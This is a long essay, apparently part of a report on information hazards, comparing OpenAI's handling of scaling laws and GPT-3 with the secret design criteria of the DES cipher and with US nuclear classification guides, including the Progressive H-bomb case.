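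Some of the delay was deliberate. Toby Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff about it for *The artefacts of intelligence*, his Oxford thesis on how AI researchers share their work. One said that delaying the paper was something the company could do out of concern about AGI, but that a few months "doesn't really count." The wait was tense because a competitor might have published first. The team tried to write the paper to avoid hype, and included the system's weaknesses.

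In February 2020, less than a month after the scaling laws appeared, the journalist Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review that one of OpenAI's biggest secrets was its next project. Her sources described a system trained on images, text and other data with "massive computational resources." According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), she had spent three days at the company and found a gap between its public statements and its private conduct. In *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, an interview with Hao about her 2025 book, Brodsky dates the start of OpenAI's move away from open research to early 2019.

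OpenAI therefore published the general law but concealed what it was building. The interviews about the delay concern GPT-3, so they are not evidence that anyone at OpenAI considered the law itself dangerous. Kaplan and colleagues did thank Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who both worked on AI risk, for discussions and comments on drafts.

### The case against the GPT-3 paper

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, largely answered the question that Kaplan and colleagues had left open. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind, and could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. It scored 64% on a set of trivia questions with no examples and 71% with several, matching or beating systems that were trained specifically for the task and tested under the same conditions. Brown and colleagues cited the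 scaling trend as a reason to expect such gains.

OpenAI kept the trained model on its own servers, partly to prevent misuse. Shevlane recorded an objection from some researchers who worried about AI risk. They thought the real danger was the paper, an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms, because it showed onlookers how much a laboratory could achieve just by spending more on compute.

The effect of publication is the difference between when other laboratories built similar systems and when they would have built them if OpenAI had published nothing. Only the first date is observable. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The South Korean company Naver announced a comparable model after a year, and Meta released an open replication, OPT-175B, after 23 months. Cottier thought a year was more than enough time for such a project, so these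 laboratories probably began after they had seen GPT-3.

The testimony about motives is limited. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind's work on larger language models began soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push." Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought somebody else would inevitably have reached the same scale but could not guess when. An unnamed researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had probably led other laboratories to move in this direction about a year early.

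Cottier combined three estimates of when experts would have expected a system like GPT-3:

| Basis | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for unusually large projects | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| The unnamed researcher's remark | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is 11 months. The result depends heavily on the weights, since the two estimates from the compute trend are almost two years apart. Cottier's best guess for the effect on Google and DeepMind was smaller, about six months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months.

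If six months is right, OpenAI's four-month delay may have gained less than four months. Suppose that without publication another laboratory would have made the same discovery after six months on average, with the same chance each month until it did. The delay then gains only about 2.9 months on average, because the other laboratory sometimes makes the discovery before the four months are over.

Published records provide some evidence that doesn't rely on memory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the field had been training ever larger models because of Kaplan and colleagues' findings. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), whose authors include Kaplan and Dario Amodei, similarly attributes the rapid development of such models to their predictable improvement and useful abilities.

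But other laboratories seem to have followed the example of GPT-3, a working system, more closely than they followed the law. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. If that was the right amount for its size, then by Kaplan and colleagues' rule Gopher, with 1.6 times as many parameters, should have had about 360 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with three times as many, about 450 billion. Gopher actually had 300 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 270 billion.

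### Similar curves in 2017

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported such regularities before OpenAI did. It found power laws in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using experiments at the Chinese company Baidu that took about 50 years of processor time. In language modelling, the loss fell as the amount of data grew, with an exponent of about 0.066 for models that predicted words and 0.095 for some that predicted characters. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for data was also 0.095, though they used a different unit of text.

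Hestness and colleagues also explained how a company could use the curves to decide whether to collect more data, estimate the compute it needed for a target accuracy, and test new designs with little compute on small data sets. They wrote that the results underscored "the importance of continued computational scaling," but no rush to build giant language models followed.

This is evidence that a formula is not enough to start a race, but the two papers differ in important ways. Hestness and colleagues mostly studied the effect of more data, and did not work out the best way to spend a fixed amount of compute. Their conclusion for language was also rather discouraging. With an exponent of 0.066, halving the loss takes nearly 40,000 times as much data, and they wrote that language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, improvement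 took little extra data and a lot of extra compute, which a rich company could buy.

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) came closer still. It gave a law for model size and data together four months before Kaplan and colleagues did, and it criticized earlier work for showing power laws without providing tools to predict a given model's performance. Because other researchers already had much of what Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, their law was not a very dangerous secret by the rarity test in Nonlinear's digest, and withholding it would probably have gained little time.

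People at OpenAI paid attention to the earlier results. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the work of Hestness and colleagues was perhaps the closest to their own, and that the 2019 paper had fitted a similar formula. Amodei, who guided Kaplan's project, had led a speech-recognition paper at Baidu. Hestness and colleagues cite that paper for gains that followed a power law. So the published curves may have had a large effect through a few readers who believed them and had the money to act.

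Most researchers took longer to believe it, even after GPT-3. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, recalls that the GPT-3 paper met "remarkably little interest from researchers." OpenAI published no blog post and ran no press campaign. Public interest came after OpenAI let some people use the system and they shared what it could do. Even then, Gwern doubted that many organisations would change their research philosophies, let alone start an arms race.

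Within two years, nine more systems comparable to GPT-3 existed. Gwern had understood the model of research but misjudged how others would respond to it, and anyone deciding whether to publish such a model could make the same mistake. OpenAI's modest paper delayed the attention only briefly, because the company also wanted customers to use the system.

The order of events doesn't quite separate the effect of the scaling law from that of the GPT-3 demonstration. The law was public for only four months before GPT-3, too short a time to show what it would have done alone. It also helped OpenAI decide to build GPT-3, and afterwards it gave competitors a reason to think that still larger systems would work. But there is a stronger case against the demonstration than against the law, and the demonstration had much of its effect only when people could try it.

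### A competitor corrects the law

The published law was badly wrong about how to divide additional compute between model size and data. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2.

They traced the error largely to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually reduce it during training, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model and measured the loss partway through. At 20 billion tokens, a run planned for 130 billion is still taking large steps, so its loss is higher than that of a run planned to end there. This made short training runs look worse than they were and distorted the comparison between model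 size and data. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also very small.

To test their correction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests, including a broad exam on which it scored 67.5%, over seven percentage points higher. It also needed much less compute to run.

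The correction took 26 months and came from a rival with enough compute to repeat the experiments. Other people then found faults in the correction without a large budget. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data and showed that one of their three methods had given poor estimates with implausibly narrow confidence intervals. The revised estimates agreed better with the other two methods, so the main conclusion still held.

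This is both the clearest benefit of publishing the model and the clearest difficulty with it, because correcting a model of AI research may also make it more useful for building AI. Between 2020 and 2022, the mistaken law encouraged laboratories to waste compute on models that were too large. Hoffmann and colleagues' correction showed everybody how to get better models from the same chips, so someone who wanted to slow AI down might have preferred to leave the mistake uncorrected.

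That would have been a poor plan for a safety institute, which would have had to find the mistake privately and hope no company did, while everyone else made forecasts from false figures. But the example shows that open debate about a list of ingredients can do harm by improving the list, even if the original was too inaccurate to be very dangerous.

The correction isn't final either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local fits to data, because different experiments can produce different slopes. Companies also have a reason to depart from Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the finished model. A company has to spend more on training to reach the same loss with a smaller model, but each use of the smaller model costs less.

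### Forecasts and legal thresholds

Forecasters also used the published laws. Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive used scaling results to estimate how much data and compute a very large model would need. In *The replication and emulation of GPT-3*, Cottier (2022) used Hoffmann and colleagues' law to estimate the cost of replicating GPT-3. He found that cheaper computing, published information and open software had greatly reduced that cost in two years. Even so, only well-funded companies, and collaborations involving companies, universities and governments, had built comparable models, which gave governments a reason to monitor large purchases of compute.

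Legislators have used training compute to set legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so the European threshold is roughly 30 times higher.

These thresholds don't depend on the exact exponents, only on the weaker claim that more training compute usually means a more capable system. But if the evidence for that claim were secret, a law that used these thresholds would be hard to defend in public, and companies could not object to a threshold whose basis they were not allowed to see.

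However, training compute and ability are now less closely related. *Scaling inference* reproduces two charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with its o1 model, which can work through a problem at length before it answers. The charts show that o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used in training and with the logarithm of the compute used to answer. A threshold based on training compute does not count the compute used to answer.

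### What laboratories publish now

The o1 charts showed how performance rose with compute but gave no amounts of compute on their axes. Competitors could learn that longer thinking improved results, but not how much compute OpenAI had used. The trend may still have been more valuable to them than the amounts, since it suggested which research to pursue.

OpenAI had taken a similar approach with GPT-4 in 2023. "GPT-4 Technical Report" said that the company had accurately predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It did not disclose the model's size, data or training compute, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important later.

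Companies disclose more about models whose weights they release. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, OpenAI said training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations, ten times as many as GPT-3 required and a third of the European threshold. A single total helps a regulator check which rules apply, but nobody can derive a scaling law from it.

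OpenAI has also begun to publish figures about the pace of its own research. Fortune (2026) reported in September that experiments per OpenAI researcher had reached their highest level in mid-August since the company began counting in January 2025, and that AI agents now did much of researchers' technical troubleshooting. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Outsiders can use figures like these to judge how fast a laboratory is moving, but they learn much less from them than from a scaling law about what the laboratory should try next.

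## The Data Encryption Standard: design criteria kept secret until 1994

OpenAI published its scaling law but concealed what it was building. IBM and the US government did the reverse with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that became the federal standard in 1977. They published the whole cipher, including all its tables of numbers, but not why they chose those numbers.

The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wanted one cipher to protect the government's unclassified data, but few people outside military and intelligence organisations knew how to design one. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history of the project, a public call in 1973 brought no acceptable design. IBM answered a second call in 1974 with a cipher from its work for banks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks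 codes for the government, evaluated IBM's cipher and recommended changes. Landau (2000) explains in *Standing the Test of Time* that the NSA was reluctant to design a public cipher itself, because people who learned to break it might then be able to break the agency's other ciphers.

Seventeen years after DES became the standard, Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained the secrecy in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). By 1974 the team knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis, and it designed DES to resist it. Coppersmith wrote that the design criteria were kept secret after discussions with the NSA because they would have revealed the attack, which worked against many ciphers. Publishing it would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. Kosoy feared that good criteria for judging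 AI results might themselves be dangerous. DES is a documented case of this, since the rules for telling a strong cipher from a weak one also showed how to break the weak ones.

### Following a difference through the cipher

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key, in sixteen rounds. Each round combines half of the message with some of the key bits and feeds the result into eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each replacing six bits with four. The rest of DES is linear, which roughly means an attacker could undo it by solving simple equations, so the cipher's security depends on the S-boxes.

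In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker follows the difference between two messages, because the unknown key bits that enter in every round soon make a single message impossible to follow. Suppose the six bits on their way to the first table are 010111 in one message and 100011 in the other. They differ in the first, second and fourth places, which cryptographers write as 110100. DES then flips some of the bits, depending on the key. If the six key bits are 010011, it flips the second, fifth and sixth bits in both messages, and the inputs to the table become 000100 and 110000. These still differ in the same three places, as they would under any other key.

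The first table replaces the two inputs with 1101 and 1111, which differ only in the third place (0010). There are 32 pairs of inputs with the difference 110100 and 16 possible output differences, so an even table would produce each output difference for two pairs. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) shows that this table produces 0010 for eight of the 32 pairs, so an attacker who guesses 0010 will be right a quarter of the time. The table never produces eight of the other 15 differences.

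By making such bets in round after round, the attacker predicts a pattern of differences that a small fraction of message pairs will follow almost to the end. The attacker then has a huge number of suitable pairs encrypted and looks for those that come out as predicted. Such a pair reveals part of the key. For example, if a difference of 110100 has become 0100, only two of the 64 possible inputs to the first table fit. In the last round the attacker can see the message bits before they are combined with the key, so only two candidates remain for six bits of the key.

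### What the criteria achieved

Criterion S-7 limits how often an attacker can correctly guess a table's output difference from its input difference. For any input difference, at most eight of the 32 input pairs with that difference may share an output difference, so a guess about one table is right at most a quarter of the time. The first table is exactly at this limit. If the tables behave independently, the chances multiply, to at most 1/16 for two tables and about one in a million for ten.

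Most of the other criteria make differences spread, so the attacker has to guess the output differences of many tables. Coppersmith found that, with one exception, a pattern must involve an average of at least 1.6 tables per round. Over sixteen rounds that is at least 25.6 tables, so the chance that a pair of messages follows the pattern is at most (1/4)^25.6, or about 2^−51.

The exception is a pattern that involves three neighbouring tables in every second round and none in the rounds between. Biham and Shamir also found ways to avoid betting on the first and last rounds, so the pattern has to hold for only twelve rounds. That means six rounds with three tables each. S-7 alone would allow a chance of (1/4)^18, or 2^−36, and the attacker might need only about 69 billion pairs. The designers therefore added criterion S-8 to make this pattern less likely. The attacker's best chance of getting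 through the three tables is now

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192,

which is about 1 in 234 instead of 1 in 64. The chance of doing so six times in a row is 2^−47.2, and the attack needs about 2^47.2 chosen messages, or 160 trillion. By this calculation S-8 made the attack about 2,400 times harder.

Trying every key would take up to 2^56 encryptions, about 450 times as many. But Coppersmith pointed out that an attacker can try keys on their own computers, whereas the chosen messages have to be encrypted by a machine that holds the secret key. At a million messages per second, that machine would need five years.

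### Suspicion and the Senate review

In September 1976 NBS invited 42 people to a workshop to look for weaknesses in the proposed standard. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records that participants asked why the S-boxes were not random. The designer replied that random tables would be insecure. The IBM team had derived its criteria independently, but some of them coincided with classified ones, and the team had agreed not to publish them. Outsiders therefore knew, before DES became the standard, that secret criteria existed.

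One participant had studied the tables and found no weakness, but thought their structure might resemble one that could hide a trap door, a deliberate flaw that would let the NSA read messages. The designer answered that IBM had built in no trap door and had found no accidental one in 17 person-years of analysis. Most participants accepted that the structure was meant to strengthen the cipher. Some thought IBM should be free to publish criteria it had discovered for itself, even if the government considered them classified.

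Another suggestion was to combine three sets of S-boxes, one chosen by NBS, one by the designer and one by the engineers' association IEEE, so that no single party could plant a flaw. But combining them would generally have destroyed the properties that the criteria required and left S-boxes that were close to random. Biham and Shamir later showed that DES with random S-boxes is very easy to break. The people who made the suggestion had no way of knowing that it would weaken DES, because the criteria were secret.

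Critics also thought the 56-bit key was too short. IBM had originally planned 64 bits. According to Landau, there were persistent rumours that the NSA had pressed for a shorter key, while IBM said its engineers needed eight bits for error checking. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the inventors of public-key cryptography, described a $20 million machine that would try every key in 20 hours, using a million chips that each tested a million keys a second. Experts at the NBS workshops thought such a machine would cost at least $72 million, and one participant estimated $200 million and said nobody would ever build it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

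The critics were therefore right to worry about the key length, although DES had lasted longer than many of them expected. They were wrong about the S-boxes, which the changes had strengthened, according to NIST. Anyone could count the possible keys and argue about the price of chips, but outsiders could not judge the S-boxes without knowledge that IBM and the NSA had withheld.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began examining the allegations in late 1977. Its staff interviewed people from the NSA, NBS, IBM and elsewhere and analysed over 200 pages of documents. The full study was classified, but the committee released a four-page summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). It concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design. It also found that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, had "indirectly assisted"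 with the S-boxes, and had certified that, to its knowledge, the cipher had no mathematical weaknesses.

The committee was a trusted intermediary of the kind Taylor proposed, but a poor one for this purpose. Its summary included no independent analysis of the S-boxes, so readers still had to rely on the NSA, the agency under suspicion, for assurance that these had no weaknesses. It explained the secrecy only by repeating IBM's statement that the NSA's tests had produced sensitive information. That statement fits awkwardly with the designer's claim that IBM had derived the criteria independently, and readers could not reconcile the two. The committee's finding agrees with what Coppersmith disclosed later, but it did not end the suspicion. In 1994 Coppersmith still wrote that one purpose of his paper was to dispel the idea of a trap door.

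### Independent rediscovery

The attack became public because other people found it, partly by studying weaker ciphers. The Japanese company NTT introduced the cipher FEAL in 1987, and a year later Bert den Boer broke the first version by comparing encryptions of related messages. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on differential cryptanalysis in 1988, and FEAL motivated their first version of the attack. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it. In 1990 Sean Murphy published the method in an attack on FEAL, and several papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed. With so many people close to the same idea, the secret could hardly have lasted much longer.

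Even so, the secret had lasted about 16 years, whereas OpenAI gained at most a few months by delaying the GPT-3 paper. Very few outsiders worked on ciphers in the mid-1970s. DES helped change this by giving them a cipher to study that the NSA had certified as secure. NIST quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier as saying that DES "did more to galvanize the field of cryptanalysis than anything else." By publishing the cipher, IBM and the government helped create the community that rediscovered what they had withheld.

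Several of the criteria were known long before 1994. The tables were public, and by 1976 Hellman and colleagues had worked backwards from them to recover some of the criteria. Biham and Shamir list S-4, S-5 and S-6 among those already known, and all three concern pairs of inputs with a particular difference. Knowing such criteria evidently did not make the attack obvious. Perhaps S-7 would have revealed it, since S-7 sets an exact limit on how uneven a table may be, or perhaps IBM and the NSA overestimated how much readers would infer.

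Biham and Shamir tested the attack on DES, on altered versions of it and on other ciphers:

| Cipher | Chosen messages needed |
|---|---|
| DES | 2^47 |
| DES with its S-boxes in one particular different order | about 2^38 |
| Khafre, with 16 rounds | about 1,500 |
| FEAL, with eight rounds | about 128 |
| GDES, a variant of DES meant to be faster | 6 |

Biham and Shamir's results show that the criteria were sound and that the secret was valuable. They found that almost any structural change made DES weaker against differential cryptanalysis, and that changing a single entry in one table could do so. Shortly before their book went to press, Coppersmith told them that his team had known of the attack since 1974.

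The results also show how secrecy harmed other people. The designers of FEAL presented it as better than DES in several respects, and Matsui (2018), in *25 Years of Linear Cryptanalysis*, calls it the first commercially successful cipher in Japan. Because its designers did not know which attacks they had to defend against, its users were vulnerable to anyone who did. For an intelligence agency, this was an advantage of keeping the secret.

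### The attack the designers missed

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric broke DES with another attack, introduced in *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher*. The attack uses sums of bits that match more or less often than expected by chance. A sum is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. In the fifth S-box, one input bit equals the sum of the four output bits for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs, instead of the expected 32. By linking such biases from round to round, Matsui obtained equations that revealed 26 bits of the key, and he found the other 30 by trying every possibility. The experiment took 12 computers 50 days.

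| Attack on DES | Amount needed | What the attacker has to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every key | up to 2^56 trials | a message and its encryption |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 2^47.2 messages | encryptions of messages the attacker chose |
| Linear cryptanalysis | 2^43 messages | any messages, with their encryptions |

The designers had considered part of the problem. Criterion S-2 required that no single output bit be too close to a sum of input bits, but the bias in the fifth S-box involves all four output bits together. Coppersmith wrote that a stronger rule covering combinations of output bits would have been more useful but, as far as he remembered, was not among the criteria.

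The order of the S-boxes also suggests that IBM didn't know of linear cryptanalysis. Matsui (1995), in *On correlation between the order of S-boxes and the strength of DES*, found that the order was good against differential cryptanalysis, though not the best, and very weak against linear cryptanalysis. He later tested all 40,320 possible orders and found that 85% would have resisted the linear attack better. Many of these were no weaker against the differential attack, so a designer who knew of both attacks could have chosen one of them. Matsui concluded that the designers had been unlucky.

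We can infer much less about the NSA from this evidence. Before linear cryptanalysis became public, Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack his team had known, and he refused to answer. A determined sceptic could therefore suppose that the NSA had noticed the weakness to linear cryptanalysis and kept quiet, but that weakness would have made a poor trap door because an eavesdropper would need about 70 terabytes of known text encrypted under the same key.

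Open criteria might have helped, since a reader in 1977 could have asked why S-2 covered only single output bits. Outsiders improved on the criteria once they were public. In *DES S-box Generator*, De Meyer and Vaudenay added a limit on linear bias to Coppersmith's list and wrote a program that produces a complete set of S-boxes in about a minute. Judging by Matsui's figures for the best patterns over sixteen rounds, these S-boxes would make a differential attack roughly 160 times harder and a linear attack roughly 60 times harder.

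But people could see the bias without the criteria, because the tables were public. Shamir presented it at a conference in 1985, and Matt Franklin found it independently. Matsui was the first to work out how to use it against the full cipher, eight years later, and he credits both FEAL and differential cryptanalysis with leading him there. The main benefit of open criteria would probably have been indirect. They would have made differential cryptanalysis public in the 1970s, and linear cryptanalysis might have followed by the 1980s, too late for the original standard but possibly in time for one of the reviews NBS held every five years. Attackers would also have had both methods sooner.

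### An open competition for the successor

Before it tried openness, the government tried secrecy again in 1993 with SKIPJACK, a classified cipher for a system that would let officials recover users' keys with a court order. Five experts, including Walter Tuchman, the main designer of DES, examined the cipher and found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Smid (2021) recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that their finding changed few minds, although part of the opposition was to the key recovery and would have remained even if the cipher had been public. The experts appear to have been right, since cryptographers considered SKIPJACK strong for the length of its key when the government published it in 1998. But in 1994 Matt Blaze had found a security flaw in the key recovery system around it.

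NIST began an open competition in 1997 to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor to DES. Each entrant had to submit a full specification and an analysis of how the cipher resisted known attacks. NIST received fifteen complete entries from ten countries. At the first conference, rival cryptographers found a flaw in Deutsche Telekom's entry, and by the second, people had claimed attacks on five of the fifteen. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* discusses whether the finalists' S-boxes could contain trap doors. The designers of MARS, IBM's entry, explained how they had generated its S-box and why it was unlikely to contain a trap door. The winning cipher, designed by two Belgian cryptographers, became the standard in 2001.

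The competition produced a trusted cipher without secret criteria, but only after both attacks had become public. Landau notes that these attacks often determined the finalists' choice of operations and number of rounds. A similar competition in 1974 would have drawn few entrants and forced the government either to publish differential cryptanalysis or to reject weak entries without saying why.

NIST could still have faced the same choice in the 1990s. It wanted the NSA's help in evaluating the entries, but the NSA might have reported a classified weakness in one of them. NIST would have had to mark that entry down without giving the reason. Smid, who was responsible for developing the standard, writes that NIST discussed this with the NSA and found no good solution. NIST went ahead, hoping the situation would not arise, and it never did.

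## Nuclear classification: secret rules about what is secret

Since 1946, the US government has used classification guides to specify which facts about nuclear weapons are secret, and some of the guides are secret too. The law behind them applies to everyone, including people who aren't allowed to read them. The secret criteria behind DES were narrower, covering only one cipher.

That law is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress replaced with a new version in 1954. The 1946 act created a category called Restricted Data, which now covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material they need, or using that material to generate energy. Data leaves the category if the government declassifies it. Other information, such as military plans, becomes secret when an official classifies it. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department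 of Energy Classification* (1995) explains that the Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for making the weapons, regards Restricted Data as "born classified," meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, even if the government had nothing to do with it.

A physicist without a security clearance can therefore produce classified information through her own work. The Act forbids her to share it if she has reason to believe that doing so would injure the United States or give another country an advantage. The government last classified privately generated nuclear information in 2001, according to a Federation of American Scientists review of *Restricted Data*, Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy.

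### What a guide gives away

The Act names broad subjects, and a classification guide defines what is classified within them by listing topics and giving each a level, such as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. In 1995, about 5,000 people at DOE and its contractors had authority to classify documents, and there were some 880 detailed guides at headquarters and in the field.

Such a guide may itself need protection. Suppose the guide for the invented AI institute has an entry that reads "the fact that learning after training is the main obstacle to AGI: Secret." Anyone who reads the entry learns the secret. A vaguer entry, such as "certain facts about obstacles to AGI: Secret," would be safer to hand out, but a reviewer couldn't use it to decide whether to release the immunology method.

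John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who had helped run the early system, wrote in *Physics Today* in November 1950 that nobody could define accurately what was to remain secret without making "undesirable revelations in the definition itself." Reviewers at the time checked technical papers against what he called a secret declassification guide.

The secrecy has never been total. The National Research Council found in 1995 that only some volumes of the Department of Energy's main guide were classified, and the department sets out its general criteria in a public regulation. But old guides can stay secret for a long time. Greenewald (2015), in *Weapons Classification Guide*, published a guide from 1960 that took about eight years to obtain and still had large parts missing.

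The Department of Energy (2006) gave a different reason for deleting passages from a guide to historical records before releasing it. It described the passages as unclassified but sensitive and said they would show terrorists how it protected information. This reason is weaker than Manley's because it could apply to almost any security rule.

Secret guides also make individual decisions hard to dispute. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that documents may stay secret because a guide says so and the person redacting them judges that it applies. A historian who can't read the guide can't tell whether that person misread it.

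### Two early answers

The government first had to draw a line in August 1945, when the bombing of Japan made the Manhattan Project famous. Within days of the attack on Nagasaki, it published a general account of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to the project's head, General Leslie Groves, had written rules for what the account could include. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, gives three tests, each of which a fact could pass in either of two ways:

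1. It was important for understanding the project, or it was of real scientific interest and likely to help American researchers.
2. Competent scientists already knew it, or they could deduce or guess it once they knew that the project had succeeded.
3. It had no real bearing on making bombs, or 15 people, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

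Quist says that a fact had to pass all three tests, though the rules as he quotes them join the last two with "or." Like Kosoy's scales, the rules name no secret facts, so publishing them would do little harm. They define rarity with a number, while Nonlinear's digest and Kosoy's originality scale leave it vague. But only someone who knew the project could judge whether a fact had a real bearing on making bombs.

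The Smyth Report showed outsiders what they could safely discuss and helped protect the rest. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history on a DOE website, officials thought releasing some information would make it easier to keep the most sensitive parts secret. Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission faced severe penalties. But the report was too crude to serve as a permanent boundary. The project had produced a mass of research, much of it useful to industry and medicine, and Manley thought it neither desirable nor feasible to release only what Smyth had included.

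In November 1945 Groves therefore asked Tolman for a declassification policy. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, weighed benefits such as scientific progress against harm to military security, diplomacy and patents. It sorted topics into those to release immediately, when international events allowed, or only after the threat of atomic war had really diminished. The committee thought close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the country "disastrously" in perhaps twenty years. The right amount of secrecy depended on a forecast, as it does in Kosoy's distinction between midgame and endgame.

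The committee's general views appeared in a press release in February 1946, but the guide based on its work, dated 30 March, was classified. The committee had advised against giving reviewers the whole guide because it gave an overall picture of the project, so each reviewer received only the parts for his own field.

This was an early form of the ingredient-list problem, because the full list was more sensitive than its separate entries. Manley reported the same worry about collecting scattered facts in one book. He also gave the obvious reply that a reasonably active competitor would be willing to collect them.

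The guide's writers did not foresee that the Army would at first refuse to release anything the guide did not specifically call unclassified. Several scientists objected that the guide was meant to give broad guidance and leave the details to the reviewers, and they prevailed. By the end of 1946 the reviewers had released about 500 documents.

### The Progressive case

By 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from the Army, had a rule against commenting on general articles by people without access to secrets. Manley explained that a comment might itself reveal classified information. DOE, which later inherited the Commission's secrets, went well beyond commenting in 1979.

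Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, on how the hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that ordinary citizens could understand the subject and question official policy. According to an account quoted by a commenter on Kosoy's post, Morland worked mostly from easily available sources, and the drawings that most inspired him came from the *Encyclopedia Americana*. He also talked to former Los Alamos scientists, sometimes using technical terms he didn't understand to see how they would respond.

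Judge Warren recounts in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) that the magazine sent the article to DOE on 27 February and asked it to verify the technical details. DOE replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. *The H-Bomb Case*, a later account, reports that at a meeting on 2 March the editor, Erwin Knoll, said he found it hard to believe that a writer with Morland's limited background had so easily uncovered such an important secret. The magazine decided to publish, and the government went to court.

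Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication on 26 March. He knew of no earlier case in which an American court had stopped a publication in this way. His main reason was that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could put that right, whereas wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war.

He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb without a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought the article might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys." His example was a French team in the late 1930s that overlooked a basic point about chain reactions, which no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

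To justify the injunction, Warren had to say what was special about the article. He found that public sources suggested several possible designs, that none of them correctly described the type the United States used, and that Morland's article was more accurate and comprehensive than anything yet published. Bethe, a leading physicist who gave evidence for the government, said the article described the essential design. Both statements were public, and the court's finding answered the magazine's earlier question to DOE about whether Morland was right.

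Confirming which design is right can save a foreign laboratory years of work. Suppose public hints point to five designs, and the laboratory needs two years to test each. Finding the one that works would take six years on average if it tested them in random order, but only two if it already knew which was right. Readers of the ruling learned that a freelance writer had described the design correctly, although the ruling did not print it. Anyone who obtained his article or repeated his research would know they had the right design.

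Warren had considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him, but decided it would only add to the opinions he already had. He also offered the parties five mediators, including two senior weapons scientists, who would receive clearances and discuss the specific deletions, but the two sides did not both accept. Mediation would have kept the argument about accuracy out of a public ruling, although readers could still have learned something from any visible gaps in the article.

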